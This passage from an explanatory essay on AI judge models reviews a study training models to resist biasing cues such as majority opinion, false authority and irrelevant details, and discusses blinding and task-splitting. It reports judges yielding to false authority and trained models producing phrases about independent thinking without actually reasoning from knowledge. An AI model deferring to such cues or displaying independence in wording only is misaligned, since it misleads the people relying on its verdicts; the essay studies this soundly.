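The smaller model's resistance to the majority carried over to authority. The larger model became more accurate when shown a false authority because it had improved in general, but the false authority lowered its accuracy by more after training than before. Wang and colleagues also tested the larger model with true appeals to authority, which raised its accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 after. They take this as a sign that the model checks such claims instead of rejecting them. But by their definition, an independent model's answer should not depend on the cue.

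The largest reported transfer is to irrelevant personal details, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. The results before training for this cue are almost identical on two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, the gains for the same cue were 1.5 and 4 points. Resistance did not carry over to answer order, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right answer came second. The abstract of the ICML conference version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, lists authority, distraction and verbosity as the unseen cues and does not mention answer order.

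Wang and colleagues give mixed evidence for their claim that prompting fails to generalize. A warning worked almost as well as training in the smaller model but made the larger one worse. In their most dramatic example, a warning cut the larger model's accuracy when no cue was present from 66.2% to 40.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so the warning probably caused some other failure, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The warnings also covered every type of cue in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning about one cue protects against another.

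The researchers also trained models to imitate examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge of the subject. Such phrases in a judge's output may therefore be learned wording rather than evidence of independent reasoning.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the training helps a judge that compares open-ended answers. Both the training and editing a model's internal representations require access to the model's weights, so a team that rents a commercial judge can't use either.

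### When an instruction is still needed

Blinding works only when a team can separate the cue from what the judge has to assess, which is hard when the cue is, for example, an essay's dialect. A model can rewrite the material first, as in the two-step method for citations, but that model then has to decide what counts as content.

Splitting the task can sometimes replace a limiting instruction. In the ibuprofen example, one judge could assess correctness without seeing the references, another could assess how easy the answer is to check, and a program could combine the scores. But suppose an answer says, "According to the package label, ibuprofen can reduce aspirin's benefit for the heart." The opening words name a source the reader can check, but they are also part of the claim, which would be false if the label didn't say this. Deleting them would change the claim the first judge assesses.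 If they stay, that judge still needs a limiting instruction to verify what the label says without giving the answer credit for naming a source.

Staged disclosure also needs an instruction. The prompt that shows the judge the earlier score has to state what the score is for, such as checking for errors the judge missed, and instruct the judge to keep its verdict if it finds none.
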